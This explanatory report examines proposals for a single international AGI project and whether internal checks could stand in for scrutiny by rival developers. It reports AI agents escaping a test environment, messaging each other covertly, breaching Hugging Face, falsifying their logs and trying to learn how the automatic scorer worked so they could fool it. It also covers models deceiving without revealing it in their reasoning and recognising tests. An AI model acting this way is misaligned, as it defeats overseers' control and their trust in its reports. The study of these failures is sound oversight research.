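# Internal checks and competing teams within a single international AGI project

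## What a single international AGI project would be

A single international AGI project is a proposed organisation that several governments would jointly sponsor and oversee, and that would have a legal or practical monopoly on developing the most advanced AI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do essentially all the cognitive work that people do. A small number of companies, each with its own owners, money and leadership, now compete to build it. A single project would end that competition, or let it continue only on terms set by one authority.

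Proposals define AGI differently. A common definition, from OpenAI's charter, is systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. A stricter one is AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than human experts. The choice matters because, under a treaty, a time limit may begin or the rules may change on the day someone declares that AGI exists.

Two other terms recur in the debate. Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend. It is hard to detect because developers cannot yet read a model's reasoning from its inner workings, and they discover some abilities only after release. Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy of them, including a thief, can run the model.

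### Three designs

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes the most restrictive design, in which an international treaty would make one secure facility the only place in the world where anyone may develop advanced AI. Signatory states would enforce the ban on everyone else by making cloud companies refuse any training run that uses more than a fixed amount of computation. The paper limits computation because training a large model takes many specialised chips, cloud companies already track the size of the runs they host, and the total amount of calculation roughly indicates how capable the model will be. It suggests a limit of 10^24 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps, or FLOP), to be lowered as better algorithms let developers do more with less computation.

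Inside the facility, researchers would begin with systems about as capable as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, and try to reach the same level with designs they could prove safe. They would move on to more capable systems only after that, and would pause if they had no proof. Security would resemble that of a nuclear weapons programme, with no internet connection, scientists working in separate compartments, lifestyle monitoring, and secrecy agreements enforced by prison sentences. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that centralising safety research could slow it down, and they mention a small network of coordinated laboratories as a looser variant.

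The paper does not specify who would be in charge. It describes no board or voting rule, and it sets aside whether states would ever agree to the plan. *Taking control* (2023), which restates MAGIC as a policy recommendation, goes only slightly further by proposing that innovation proceed once "world leaders and AI experts" have determined that it is safe and beneficial.

"Intelsat for AGI" starts instead from what the United States might accept. The philosopher William MacAskill set it out in a January 2026 note for Forethought, *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*. Its model is Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global satellite communications network. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) describes the core idea as giving other countries meaningful influence over a few decisions while the US makes the day-to-day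 ones.

The project would have nine founding members. Five (the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) already share intelligence through Five Eyes, and the other four (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) matter to the supply of advanced chips. The treaty body would contract one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to build AGI rather than build it with its own staff. It would pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than would otherwise happen. Non-members that refrained from frontier training would receive a share of the equity and restricted access to the models. Those that went ahead on their own would lose all AI-related trade with the members.

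The draft treaty in the note's appendix would give the project a less complete monopoly than the note's summary, in which members ban all frontier training outside the project. The treaty would let a member train above 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times MAGIC's limit, if the project approved and the member accepted oversight to verify that the new model could not meaningfully automate AI research. Some large outside developers might therefore survive, though not in the work that could speed up AI progress most. The draft is also meant to be provisional, with permanent arrangements to follow within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. MacAskill expects to be wrong on many details, and Forethought published the note as work in progress.

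*Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), published by the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, instead proposes a European public laboratory for trustworthy general-purpose AI that would also strengthen Europe's economy and security. The estimated cost is €30–35 billion over the first three years, including about €25 billion for data centres. In-house teams would do the sensitive work. University and company groups would do much of the rest under programme directors with wide freedom, an arrangement borrowed from ARPA, the American defence research agency. The plan would not stop anyone else from training AI models, and the laboratory's safety rules are meant to set an example for other developers.

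| | MAGIC | Intelsat for AGI | CERN for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monopoly | Yes, worldwide, above a compute limit | Yes among members, with exceptions that the project approves | No |
| Members | Any state that signs the treaty, ideally with the US and China behind it | Nine founders around the US; others may join, China included | EU and EEA states, the UK, Switzerland and Canada |
| Who builds | Staff of one secure facility | One or more companies under contract | In-house teams and outside research groups |
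| Who decides | Left open | Governments, with votes in proportion to investment and a higher threshold for major decisions | A board of member-state representatives on strategy, with two expert boards to advise it; a director on daily work |

### Monopolies and competitors under one label

People now use "CERN for AI" for almost any joint public effort in the field, and the phrase hides the difference that matters most here. Holger Hoos and Morten Irgens sit on the board of CAIRNE, a confederation of European AI laboratories. Hoos and Irgens list six features that made CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, a success:

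- a founding treaty
- independence from industry and from any single government
- a governing body with both a scientific and a political delegate from each member
- stable long-term money
- concentration in one place
- a steady flow of scientists to and from their home institutions

The list does not include a monopoly. They complain that the European Commission has given the name to a series of supercomputers and a set of research grants, neither of which has much in common with CERN.

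Hausenloy and colleagues stretch the comparison in the other direction. They cite CERN as a precedent for MAGIC because it keeps exclusive access to its own facilities. But CERN cannot forbid another laboratory to build a collider, whereas MAGIC's members would outlaw the equivalent in AI. (CERN itself has also moved into AI. In October 2026, according to CNA's *CERN and Mistral partner to build Flare*, it agreed with the French company Mistral to develop a model for collider physics. That partnership belongs to neither kind of plan.)

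If the European laboratory passed a dangerous model as safe, the same flaw might still show up in systems built by OpenAI, Google or the Chinese developers, because a public competitor would work alongside them. Under MAGIC's monopoly, nobody outside the project could lawfully train a comparable system and come across the flaw that way. The project would therefore need another way to catch what other developers would have caught.

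Intelsat for AGI is closer to MAGIC in this respect. If the treaty body hired several companies, they would keep separate staffs and owners, but the treaty body alone would fund their largest training runs and decide when to deploy the results.

### The case for one project

Supporters of a monopoly accept this loss because they think rivalry is itself dangerous. Safer designs tend to be less capable or take longer to build, and Hausenloy and colleagues argue that a competitive market therefore favours unsafe ones. A developer with no close competitor could stop without losing its lead. Forethought stresses this above all for an "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI takes over AI research and progress accelerates sharply, because a pause of only a few months could then matter a great deal. A monopolist could also bring useful applications forward and hold dangerous ones back, and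 it would find model weights easier to secure. MAGIC's proposers add that if a system can gain dangerous abilities during training, testing the finished product comes too late. Somebody has to monitor the training run and have the power to abort it, which they believe requires a central facility.

The strength of these reasons depends on the alternative. MacAskill expects an international project to race less than regulated private companies would, and to guard its weights better. He thinks security could be harder than in a project run by the US alone, since more parties would be involved. A coalition without China might also turn a race between companies into a race between blocs. He favours an international project only tentatively, and his main worries about it are bureaucracy and concentrated power.

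The case also depends on enforcement, because a monopolist can pause easily only while its monopoly holds. The compute limit that defines the monopoly is a proxy for capability, and it becomes less reliable as algorithms improve. Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge this and propose lowering the limit over time, which would bring more and more ordinary computing under the treaty.

### How far governments had gone by December 2026

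By December 2026 no group of governments had announced a joint project to build AGI. Most of that autumn's diplomacy was about overseeing existing companies. In September the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body, as Stanciuc reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026). More than 30 political leaders have backed a call for an international AI agency, according to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026). The US and China have agreed to set up a dialogue on AI, which Global Times' *What can China-US cooperation contribute to the exploration of AI governance* describes as growing common ground on safety risks.

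Six governments and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the "Paris call for AI safety and security" in November. The companies promised to permit some independent testing, give early warnings and shut systems down when things go wrong. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* noted that the American and Chinese governments, Google and Meta had not signed, and that it was unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments. None of these steps would reduce the number of developers.

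There was some talk among governments of building technology together. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) reports that Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, called in October for coalitions of like-minded countries to build and govern secure, democratic technology. The same month, the US and 16 other countries endorsed an initiative that used the term "Super Intelligence", but its substance, according to IANS's *US, 16 nations back 'super intelligence' push* (2026), was faster scientific discovery, wider access to advanced computing for researchers and new ways of funding science.

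The European Union's RAISE programme (Resource for AI Science in Europe) shows how such a plan can shrink. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, hoped in its *Response to the call for evidence on a European strategy for AI* that RAISE would become the research hub of its proposed CERN for AI, with a central team of elite researchers and general-purpose models of its own. In November 2025, the Commission launched a pilot as a "virtual institute", with €107 million in funding and a further €600 million for time at large European computing centres (InfoCom, *Νέα ευρωπαϊκή πρωτοβουλία για την επιτάχυνση των επιστημονικών ανακαλύψεων μέσω ΤΝ*, 2025). The Commission intends to expand the programme in the EU's 2028–2034 budget (StartupCafe, *UE lansează RAISE, un „institut virtual” de inteligență artificială*).

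In October 2026, the Commission added a pledging scheme. The Brussels Times' *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research* describes companies and foundations offering researchers models, computing, data and training, alongside three online platforms. Google is contributing access to its models and a shared $3 million in computing credits for up to 200 European scientists, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind, Google Cloud grant European researchers access to frontier AI models*. So far, RAISE mostly helps scientists use AI that companies have built.

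The nearest thing to joint development is the European Future AI Initiative, which the Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026) announced on 2 December. It brings together France, the Netherlands, Germany, Italy, Finland, Luxembourg and Poland. According to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle*, these states are preparing a public consortium that will pool their computing and own a non-profit laboratory, which will hire researchers and choose projects. Operations should begin in the second quarter of 2027.

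The founders value the first phase at more than €1 billion, partly in computing time and engineering help. That is roughly a thirtieth of the sum in the CERN for AI blueprint. The seven states are also considering 100 million hours of graphics-processor time a year, equal to about 11,400 chips running continuously. In early 2025, Petropoulos and colleagues were already describing private clusters of more than 100,000 chips. Europe's political leadership does not want a monopoly either. At the same summit, President Macron said that Europeans could win the AI race and wanted to, as reported in HotNews.ro's *„Urgența” situației cu care se confruntă europenii în fața SUA*.

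A monopoly on AGI therefore exists only as a proposal. Forethought argues that the details are worth working out anyway, because some event could suddenly shift political sentiment and leaders might then set up a project in a hurry. Neither MAGIC nor Intelsat for AGI sets out in detail what would replace the scrutiny that outside rivals provide. If one organisation controls the development of every frontier model, can parallel research teams, separate evaluators, an internal inspectorate and the rights of member states catch the errors that rivals would have caught, and which errors would get past all of them?

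## How rival developers catch each other's errors

Competing AI developers rarely set out to check one another's work, but competition leads them to do it anyway. Several companies work on the same problems with different staff, data and tests, so one may find a fault that another missed. This helps less if their models tend to make the same mistakes. Rivals also have a motive to look for faults, because a company that shows a competitor's model to be unsafe may win the competitor's customers. An employee who thinks a laboratory is cutting corners can also leave for another one.

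Comparing rival models can expose an error that nobody suspected. If one model helps a user plan an attack and three similar models refuse, the first model's developer can hardly argue that such behaviour is unavoidable. Rivals also publish safety techniques and test materials, which other laboratories can try on models the inventors never saw.

*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (Forethought, 2024) argues that competition may push developers to scrutinise each other's systems, publish safety research to look more responsible, and build safer products where customers can tell the difference. A merged project would leave fewer people with both the skill and the incentive to expose malpractice. Forethought worries in particular about secret loyalties, where someone builds a model to covertly serve one person or group. A single project could write checks and balances into its rules,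 but these would be "a matter of policy, not competitive survival", and its leaders could drop them more easily.

An internal substitute therefore needs testers whose methods differ, some reward for finding faults, a second system to compare with, and outsiders who can try out the results. It also has to keep working when its findings are inconvenient to the people in charge. Forethought calls its note rough and supports it with reasoning rather than cases, but two episodes from 2025 and 2026 give some idea of how well outside checking works.

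### Anthropic and OpenAI test each other's models

In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their in-house safety tests on each other's public models. Both published the results on 27 August. Each company tested the other's models through the API, the interface outside programmers use, and relaxed some of the safety filters that normally surround its own models.

Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, compared four OpenAI models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini) with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. A version of Claude did much of the testing as an automated auditor. Starting from 250 short prompts, it played the users and made up the accompanying documents and tools. The main scores come from about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and another 250 of 80 turns. Claude also scored the models,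 in most cases without being told which one it was judging, and the researchers reviewed results by hand.

GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 performed worst on misuse. When standing instructions encouraged them to comply, they gave detailed help with terrorist attacks, drugs, bombs and spyware, usually in response to a plain request. The reasoning model o3 often did as well as Anthropic's best models or better. It was also the only model that did not struggle with sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users and praising them too much. The most extreme cases, in which a model encouraged what looked like a user's delusions, were especially common in GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

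OpenAI (2025) found that the two Claude models were good at following a developer's instructions when a user pushed against them. They were weaker against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training, and sometimes answered a harmful question when the tester rephrased it as a question about the past. In tests of factual accuracy without web access, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the time, whereas OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini answered far more often but made more things up. OpenAI also built 13 simulated tasks that tempted a model to break a promise, cheat or lie about its work, and ran each one 100 times. The two companies' models schemed at almost the same rate overall.

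Little of this seems to have surprised OpenAI, which replied that Anthropic's findings generally matched its existing research priorities. It had already reported that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were easier to jailbreak than its reasoning models. The tests it said went beyond its internal priorities were the stranger ones, such as whether a model reports wrongdoing to outsiders or drifts into spiritual talk during very long conversations. Outsiders cannot check what OpenAI already knew, but the exercise made public detailed evidence about models then running in ChatGPT, written up by people who did not have to defend those products.

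Some of the most useful discoveries were about the tests themselves. OpenAI's automatic grader made Claude look more vulnerable to jailbreaks than o3 and o4-mini. When OpenAI's staff read a large selection of the failures, they concluded that grading errors explained most of the gap. The grader tended to fail a model that steered a harmful request towards something harmless instead of refusing outright, and this lowered Claude's scores more than those of OpenAI's models. A company that graded only its own models might not have noticed the problem.

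Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can read it for signs of deception. OpenAI found that o3 was typically explicit in its reasoning when it planned to lie, but Claude Opus 4 often avoided any language of deception even while it was deceiving. A developer that had studied only models like o3 might easily overrate this monitoring as a safeguard.

However, tests that a developer designs around its own models may miss weaknesses peculiar to another developer's model. OpenAI had developed almost all of its scheming scenarios by probing its own smaller reasoning models, and Anthropic had designed some of its hand-built scenarios around Claude's known problems.

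Limited access also restricted what Anthropic could test. It could not include o3-pro, OpenAI's flagship reasoning model, because its testing software did not work with the model's interface. It also could not use any test that depends on a model's private reasoning. GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors with software tools in about 6% of conversations, almost certainly because Anthropic had presented the tools in an unfamiliar format. In the scenarios meant to reveal strategic deception and self-preservation, the auditor and the scoring model both had trouble tracking what was happening, so Bowman and colleagues published no numbers for those scenarios. These behaviours matter most if the concern is a misaligned system that hides its aims.

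The exercise also provides little evidence about whether competition motivates developers to find each other's errors. The companies agreed to it in advance and swapped results before publishing, and each held unflattering findings about the other. Bowman and colleagues expect such coordinated testing to remain a small part of Anthropic's work because it requires a lot of organising and expertise in unfamiliar models. They think developers can have a wider effect by publishing their test materials for anyone to use, and Anthropic was preparing to release several of its own.

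A developer can compare its models with a rival's without the rival's cooperation. Anthropic has described a study with researchers at the Thinking Machines Lab that generated more than 300,000 scenarios in which a model must choose between competing principles. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI responded very differently to many of them. The researchers used the exercise to find contradictions and ambiguities in a model specification, the document in which a developer sets out how its model should behave. Models from the same company also differed, so a single project could probably get some of this benefit by comparing its own models.

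### Who noticed the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, several models escaped a test environment where OpenAI was measuring their hacking skills and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The models were running as agents, which use software tools to carry out long tasks on their own. Many had found a way to leave each other messages, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its accompanying technical report, and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

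| Date in 2026 | Who noticed | What they saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team inside OpenAI | An agent using the message board, and forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July alert were unaware of the message board |
| 27 June | OpenAI's security staff, after an alert | Suspicious network activity, which they traced to a hacking evaluation | On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
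| 5 July | OpenAI's security staff, after an outage | Agents in control of an internal software service | They took the service offline and closed the gaps they knew of; evaluations resumed on 7 July |
| Week of 13 July | Hugging Face | An intrusion by an unidentified system of AI agents | It responded to the intrusion and disclosed it publicly on 16 July |
| 19 July | OpenAI's security staff, after an alert | Unusual activity on OpenAI's own systems | They investigated, with no sign yet of a link to Hugging Face |
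| 20 July | OpenAI and Hugging Face together | The same stolen credentials in both investigations | OpenAI stopped the evaluation, and disclosed its role the next day |

OpenAI's staff had seen agents misbehave three times before the attack on Hugging Face, which ran from 11 to 13 July. More alarms would probably not have helped much, because the people who received the existing ones either judged that the work could go on or did not know what their colleagues had already seen. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some of the early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

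The alert on 19 July concerned the agents' activity on OpenAI's own infrastructure, which had no part in the Hugging Face attack. Two days earlier, OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the breach had affected its data. Hugging Face had gone to the authorities without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

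The two companies made the connection by comparing records. OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted the company, which confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. Hugging Face had also found the address of an OpenAI server during its investigation. OpenAI might well have worked out what had happened without the public disclosure, since it found the credentials itself, but the disclosure gave it an incident to match them to.

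Hugging Face was an unusually capable victim. It found and analysed the intrusion largely with its own AI, and reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). It first tried leading commercial models for the analysis, but their safety guardrails blocked the work, so it switched to GLM, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026). Having several developers helped here for a reason unrelated to scrutiny, because a company that could not use one model could pick another. Under a monopoly like MAGIC, an investigator might have to ask the project under suspicion for a model that could do the analysis.

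### What the reviewers added

OpenAI then brought in three outside researchers, two from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment, although the company paid for their computing. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of those agents had joined the attack.

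They also found falsified records in at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts they examined, about 7%. In these, an agent had made it look as though it had run one command when it had run another. All the cases they found were small and obvious tests of the method, but they could not rule out subtler ones. Any inspector who depends on a project's logs would have to allow for the possibility that agents had falsified them.

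The two accounts emphasize different motives for the agents. OpenAI said that a primary one was to find solutions online, though it added that many agents carried on after they had the right answer. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it. If that is right, hiding the answers better would not help much.

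The review improved as access widened. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit and a selected set of about 285 transcripts. It then invited the researchers back twice and supplied about a thousand more, and each return led them to expand and revise their findings. They tested whether the data were complete by picking 100 messages at random and trying to trace each to the agent that sent it. They estimated that the agents in their data accounted for well over 95% of the relevant message traffic.

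OpenAI still decided what the review would cover. The review did not cover the earlier incidents during training, OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation or its plans for preventing a repeat. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report, but the reviewers could say whether it had removed anything important. The reviewers had no direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure and could not question the main model involved. METR thinks a full investigation, which could take weeks or months, should trace such behaviour back to the training that produced it and ask whether the planned fixes would work, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

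The reviewers also had too much to read, so they relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack. These agents made mistakes that the researchers did not catch for some time, and they often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. Wijk and colleagues did not notice any lying but were not confident that they would have. An inspectorate with only the project's own models to work with would face the same problem constantly.

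No competing developer detected any part of this. The model behind most of the attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so no rival could have tested it. GPT-5.6 Sol, which accounted for roughly 5% of the agents involved, was publicly available, but testing it in that form might not have revealed much. When OpenAI later measured how often a model would compromise infrastructure during the same evaluation, adding ChatGPT's usual software and instructions could reduce the rate more than a hundredfold.

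This is partly good news for a single project, because victims and invited reviewers can exist without competition. It mattered that Hugging Face kept its own records, had the skill to read them, and could publish without anyone's permission. A supplier that depended on the project for its income might hesitate to publish. Victims also notice an error only after it has hurt them. MAGIC's facility would have no internet connection, so it should harm fewer outsiders, but fewer outsiders would then see its errors. It would depend on its own staff to respond better than OpenAI's did in May and June.

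### Where rivals fall short

Internal checks have a lower standard to meet than the list of four functions suggests, because companies keep much of what they learn to themselves. Bowman and colleagues say that a significant share of work on testing for misalignment happens inside companies that publish it after long delays or not at all, which they think allows blind spots to develop. A company may therefore discover a fault common to several companies' models and fix only its own. The motive to find fault also doesn't reliably lead to the truth, since a company could profit from falsely claiming that a competitor's safe model is dangerous as well as from discovering a real fault.

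Rivals also cause some of the errors they catch, because they race one another. Forethought does not claim to know whether competition on safety outweighs this, and nobody has measured either effect. Forethought suggests that regulation could restrain the worst of the racing while leaving several developers in place. If a monopoly made fewer mistakes because it could take its time, it could manage with somewhat weaker checks.

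The most serious limit is that rivals generally see only what a company has released. In the 2025 exercise, every model had already been in public use for some time. OpenAI launched GPT-5 between the testing and the publication of the results, so the findings described models it was already improving on. A competitor's test can still lead to a correction, but it comes too late to prevent harm that occurs during training or internal use, as it did at Hugging Face. Only a company's own staff can examine a model at that stage, unless the company lets outside evaluators work inside it. A single project could give several separate groups access to the model from the first day of training.

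## Parallel research teams inside one project

Parallel teams are groups inside one project that work on the same problem separately, so that the project can compare their results. CERN runs its two largest experiments this way, and several proposals for an AGI project contain something similar. Most of those proposals include several teams because nobody yet knows which method will produce safe AI. Checking an apparently successful method for hidden flaws is a different job and needs a different arrangement. A second group with early access to a model is a useful check only if it could reach a different conclusion from the first group.

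### How a comparison would work

Suppose a project has trained a model and wants to let it write and run research code with little supervision. Two teams have to judge separately whether that would be safe. A fair comparison would take roughly six steps.

1. The project divides the computing power and guarantees each team a share. A team that has to ask for machine time cannot easily pursue a suspicion that the director thinks is silly.
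2. The teams choose different methods. One might study the model's inner workings while the other puts it in simulated situations that tempt it to cheat. If both ran the same tests, they would mostly find out whether somebody had made a slip.
3. The project restricts contact. The teams can share software and general techniques, but they keep quiet about the model they are judging, because a confident early opinion from one team would influence the other.
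4. Everyone agrees in advance how the comparison will work. The teams write down the question, the results that would count as danger signs and the amount of evidence they would need. Otherwise either team could explain away an awkward result later.
5. Both teams hand in their conclusions before either sees the other's. Each then tries to reproduce the other's most important findings.
6. The project settles any disagreement by a rule it has already fixed. If one team's objection is enough to stop the model, the project will miss fewer dangers but will also stop more safe models. If both teams have to object, it will do the opposite.

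Parallel teams can check each other's judgement only if they examine the same model. If each team trains its own, their results may differ because the models differ, even if neither team has made a mistake. Separate training can still be informative. If only one of the two models learns to deceive its testers, the project can switch to the other and look for the cause by comparing how the two were trained.

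### Searching for a method and checking a result

*CERN for AI* (Juijn, Pataki and colleagues), the Centre for Future Generations' first report on a European laboratory, recommends three to ten work programmes on different approaches to trustworthy AI. One might build systems that provably stay within set limits, another combine neural networks with logical rules, and a third study what happens inside existing models. The laboratory's leaders would divide the computing power among the programmes.

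Juijn and colleagues believe that most AI companies copy one another's strategies and that their approaches are therefore strongly correlated. If so, outside rivals may catch fewer of one another's errors than we would expect from their number, and a single project that deliberately pursued different approaches could be more varied than the market it replaced. But companies may not be quite so alike, since Anthropic's and OpenAI's models showed rather different weaknesses in the 2025 exercise.

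A search of this kind succeeds if any one team finds something that works, so adding teams is worthwhile even though most of them will fail. In the Centre's later blueprint, Petropoulos and colleagues would be satisfied if only about 10% of the programmes met their goals. If each programme had a one-in-ten chance of success, independent of the others, three programmes would have a 27% chance of producing at least one success, and ten would have a 65% chance.

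Dividing the work among ten programmes does much less to catch errors. Suppose one programme announces a method for building safe models. The other nine have been working on something else, so their failures reveal almost nothing about whether the new method is safe. Someone outside the successful team would have to evaluate its model from scratch. The external reviews that the blueprint suggests at agreed milestones could do part of this, but a reviewer who reads a team's results is less able to catch errors than a second team that produces its own.

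The blueprint would also keep the programmes in close contact through technically trained "systems engineers", who would move between them, pass on discoveries and solve coordination problems, such as when a new algorithm needs a new kind of chip. DARPA, as ARPA is now called, spent 7–9% of its research budget on such people in 2017. Such contact is a sensible way to run a search, but teams that constantly exchange ideas also come to share assumptions.

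*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) makes a similar proposal for a project under the US government. The project would have a separate team for each safety agenda it pursued, because it is unclear which will succeed. The teams would meet regularly to discuss results, and could merge if one direction looked particularly promising.

Hastings-Woodhouse wants the project to keep assessing how hard it is to align AI that is smarter than people, and to be ready to halt if it is not on course. Parallel teams could provide important evidence for that assessment. If several well-funded agendas all failed to stop models from deceiving people or cheating at their tasks, that would be stronger evidence that alignment is hard than one team's failure would be. But running several teams would not show whether an agenda that seemed to succeed had actually worked.

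The looser variant of MAGIC, with several laboratories instead of one centre, is only a fallback. Hausenloy and colleagues envisage fewer than ten laboratories, each with its own scientific direction, since researchers need not all move to one site. They acknowledge that this would mean further trade-offs for security and control, but do not analyse them.

The main security drawback is that each laboratory studying the most capable models needs access to their weights, so a thief might have nine places to try instead of one. Hausenloy and colleagues also mention a "compute bank" that researchers could use remotely. That could keep the weights in one place, but remote access is hard to reconcile with a facility that is supposed to have no internet connection.

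Even at a single site, MAGIC would divide its scientists into compartments for secrecy, giving each compartment a different part of the work so that few people knew the whole. These compartments would not serve as parallel teams, because two groups that each understand half of a system cannot check each other's judgement of it.

*AI and Catastrophic Risk* (2023), by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, comes closer to describing a check. It proposes a network of non-profit laboratories in several democracies that would build defensive AI to protect people from "rogue" systems, meaning powerful AIs that pursue harmful goals, whether or not a person intended it. Governments would provide most of the money, and an umbrella organisation would set safety standards and might pool the computing power. In comments to a US advisory committee, Bengio compared the laboratories to academic ones that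 share classified research only within the network, and suggested the Five Eyes countries as possible members.

Part of his case is again that research does better when groups pursue different ideas and compete a little. He also expects the laboratories to protect people if one of them fails. If one accidentally created a rogue AI, the others could resist it with systems at least as capable. This depends on the laboratories sharing their progress, since otherwise one might get far ahead.

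Sharing techniques can also spread their flaws. If a system went rogue because of a flaw in a technique that every laboratory had adopted, the defending systems might have the same flaw. The laboratories could reduce this risk by sharing techniques freely but keeping their verdicts on each model secret until every laboratory had reached its own.

Bengio would probably object to putting his laboratories inside one project. He wants them to be independent partly because a "single strong-handed authority" over all of them could become a single point of failure. This is also an argument against the kind of monopoly MAGIC would create, although his umbrella organisation would hold some of the same powers.

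Intelsat for AGI, the plan in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, could have one research team or several. Its data centres would be spread across the member countries, with half of them in the US, so separate teams could have separate sites. But the project could hire a single company, and even two contractors would not provide a check unless the project paid one to examine the other's models.

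### How ATLAS and CMS check each other

Two large detectors, ATLAS and CMS, record proton collisions at CERN's Large Hadron Collider. Separate collaborations of scientists built the detectors to different designs, and each analyses its own data. The collaborations look for many of the same particles, so they study the same questions separately rather than dividing the topics between them.

The best-known result is the discovery of the Higgs boson. In July 2012, both collaborations announced a new particle with a mass of about 125 GeV (gigaelectronvolts, a unit of particle mass). The ATLAS Collaboration published its evidence in *Observation of a new particle* (2012). A fault in one detector could have produced a false signal, but it could hardly have produced a matching one in the other.

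In December 2015, the two collaborations again agreed, but the particle their results suggested does not exist. Both had found more pairs of photons than expected at a mass of about 750 GeV, where established theory predicted no particle. Physicists measure the strength of such an excess in standard deviations and normally require five before claiming a discovery. *Model-independent combination of diphoton constraints at 750 GeV* (2015) reported 3.6 for ATLAS and 2.6 for CMS, and cited more than 40 papers that had tried to explain the excess.

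Those numbers overstated the evidence, because they gave the odds of a chance excess at one particular mass. A team that searches a wide range of masses is much more likely to find a chance excess somewhere. *Search for resonances in diphoton events at √s=13 TeV* (ATLAS Collaboration, 2016) reported 3.9 standard deviations for the strongest excess in the 2015 data, or odds of about one in 20,000. After the team allowed for all the masses and widths it had searched, the figure dropped to 2.1, or about one in 56.

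The collider ran again in 2016, and each experiment soon had about four times as much new data as it had collected in 2015. Neither ATLAS (*Search for a high mass diphoton resonance using the ATLAS detector*, 2016) nor CMS (*Search for high-mass diphoton resonances in proton-proton collisions at 13 TeV*, 2016) found a significant excess near 750 GeV in the new data. According to a later review, *Hadron Collider Searches for Diboson Resonances* (2018), the first half of the 2016 data was enough to rule out the particle.

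Chance can produce similar bumps in two independent sets of data even if neither collaboration makes a mistake, so the agreement between the teams was weaker evidence than it looked. The teams did not claim a discovery because the standard for one is high, and the excess disappeared as they collected more data.

CMS had also used simulations to help set its rules for selecting photon pairs before it looked at the real data above 500 GeV, and it used the same rules in 2016. Its scientists therefore could not adjust the rules, even unconsciously, to make the bump larger or smaller.

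Sometimes one team reports a hint of a signal and the other checks for it. CMS twice found a faint excess near 95 GeV. Its significance was 2.8 standard deviations the first time and 2.9 after CMS had collected much more data, but only 1.3 in both cases after adjusting for the range searched. A real particle would normally stand out more as the data grew. *Search for diphoton resonances in the 66 to 110 GeV mass range* (2024) reports that ATLAS found no significant excess in the same region. One search could still miss a weak signal, so the ATLAS result makes the CMS excess less convincing but doesn't rule it out.

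### What an AGI project could not copy

More collisions settled the question at 750 GeV because every collision obeys the same physical laws, and the collider was going to produce more of them anyway. An AGI project could repeat some measurements just as easily. For example, a team can run the same test on a finished model thousands of times to find out whether one alarming answer was a fluke. Finding out whether a training method tends to produce deceptive models is harder because it would take many full training runs, and the project might be able to afford only one or two.

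Repeating a test removes only errors due to chance. If the test overlooks a certain kind of deception, it will probably overlook it the thousandth time as well. A second team helps if its methods differ enough to detect what the first team's tests miss, and it helps more when the two teams are less likely to miss the same danger. The ATLAS and CMS experiments could also miss the same errors, because they share a collider and compare their data with the same theory, but their different detectors reduce that risk.

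Physicists can also calibrate their instruments on something they already understand. The CMS Collaboration used decays of the Z boson, a well-studied particle, to measure how well it detected photons. It found that its simulation overstated the detection rate by 3.5% in one part of the detector and 6.5% in another, and corrected for the difference.

AI testers have no well-understood example of a model that is misaligned in the ways they fear most. A project could deliberately train a model with a hidden flaw and see whether each team found it. This would at least expose a team whose methods did not work, though a planted flaw may be easier to find than one that arose on its own in training.

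Unlike a particle in a physics experiment, a capable model might recognise a test and behave better than usual, so both teams could get the same misleadingly reassuring result. Using different methods would also help with this problem. A team that studies the model's inner workings might notice that it has recognised the test, while a team that only watches its behaviour would not.

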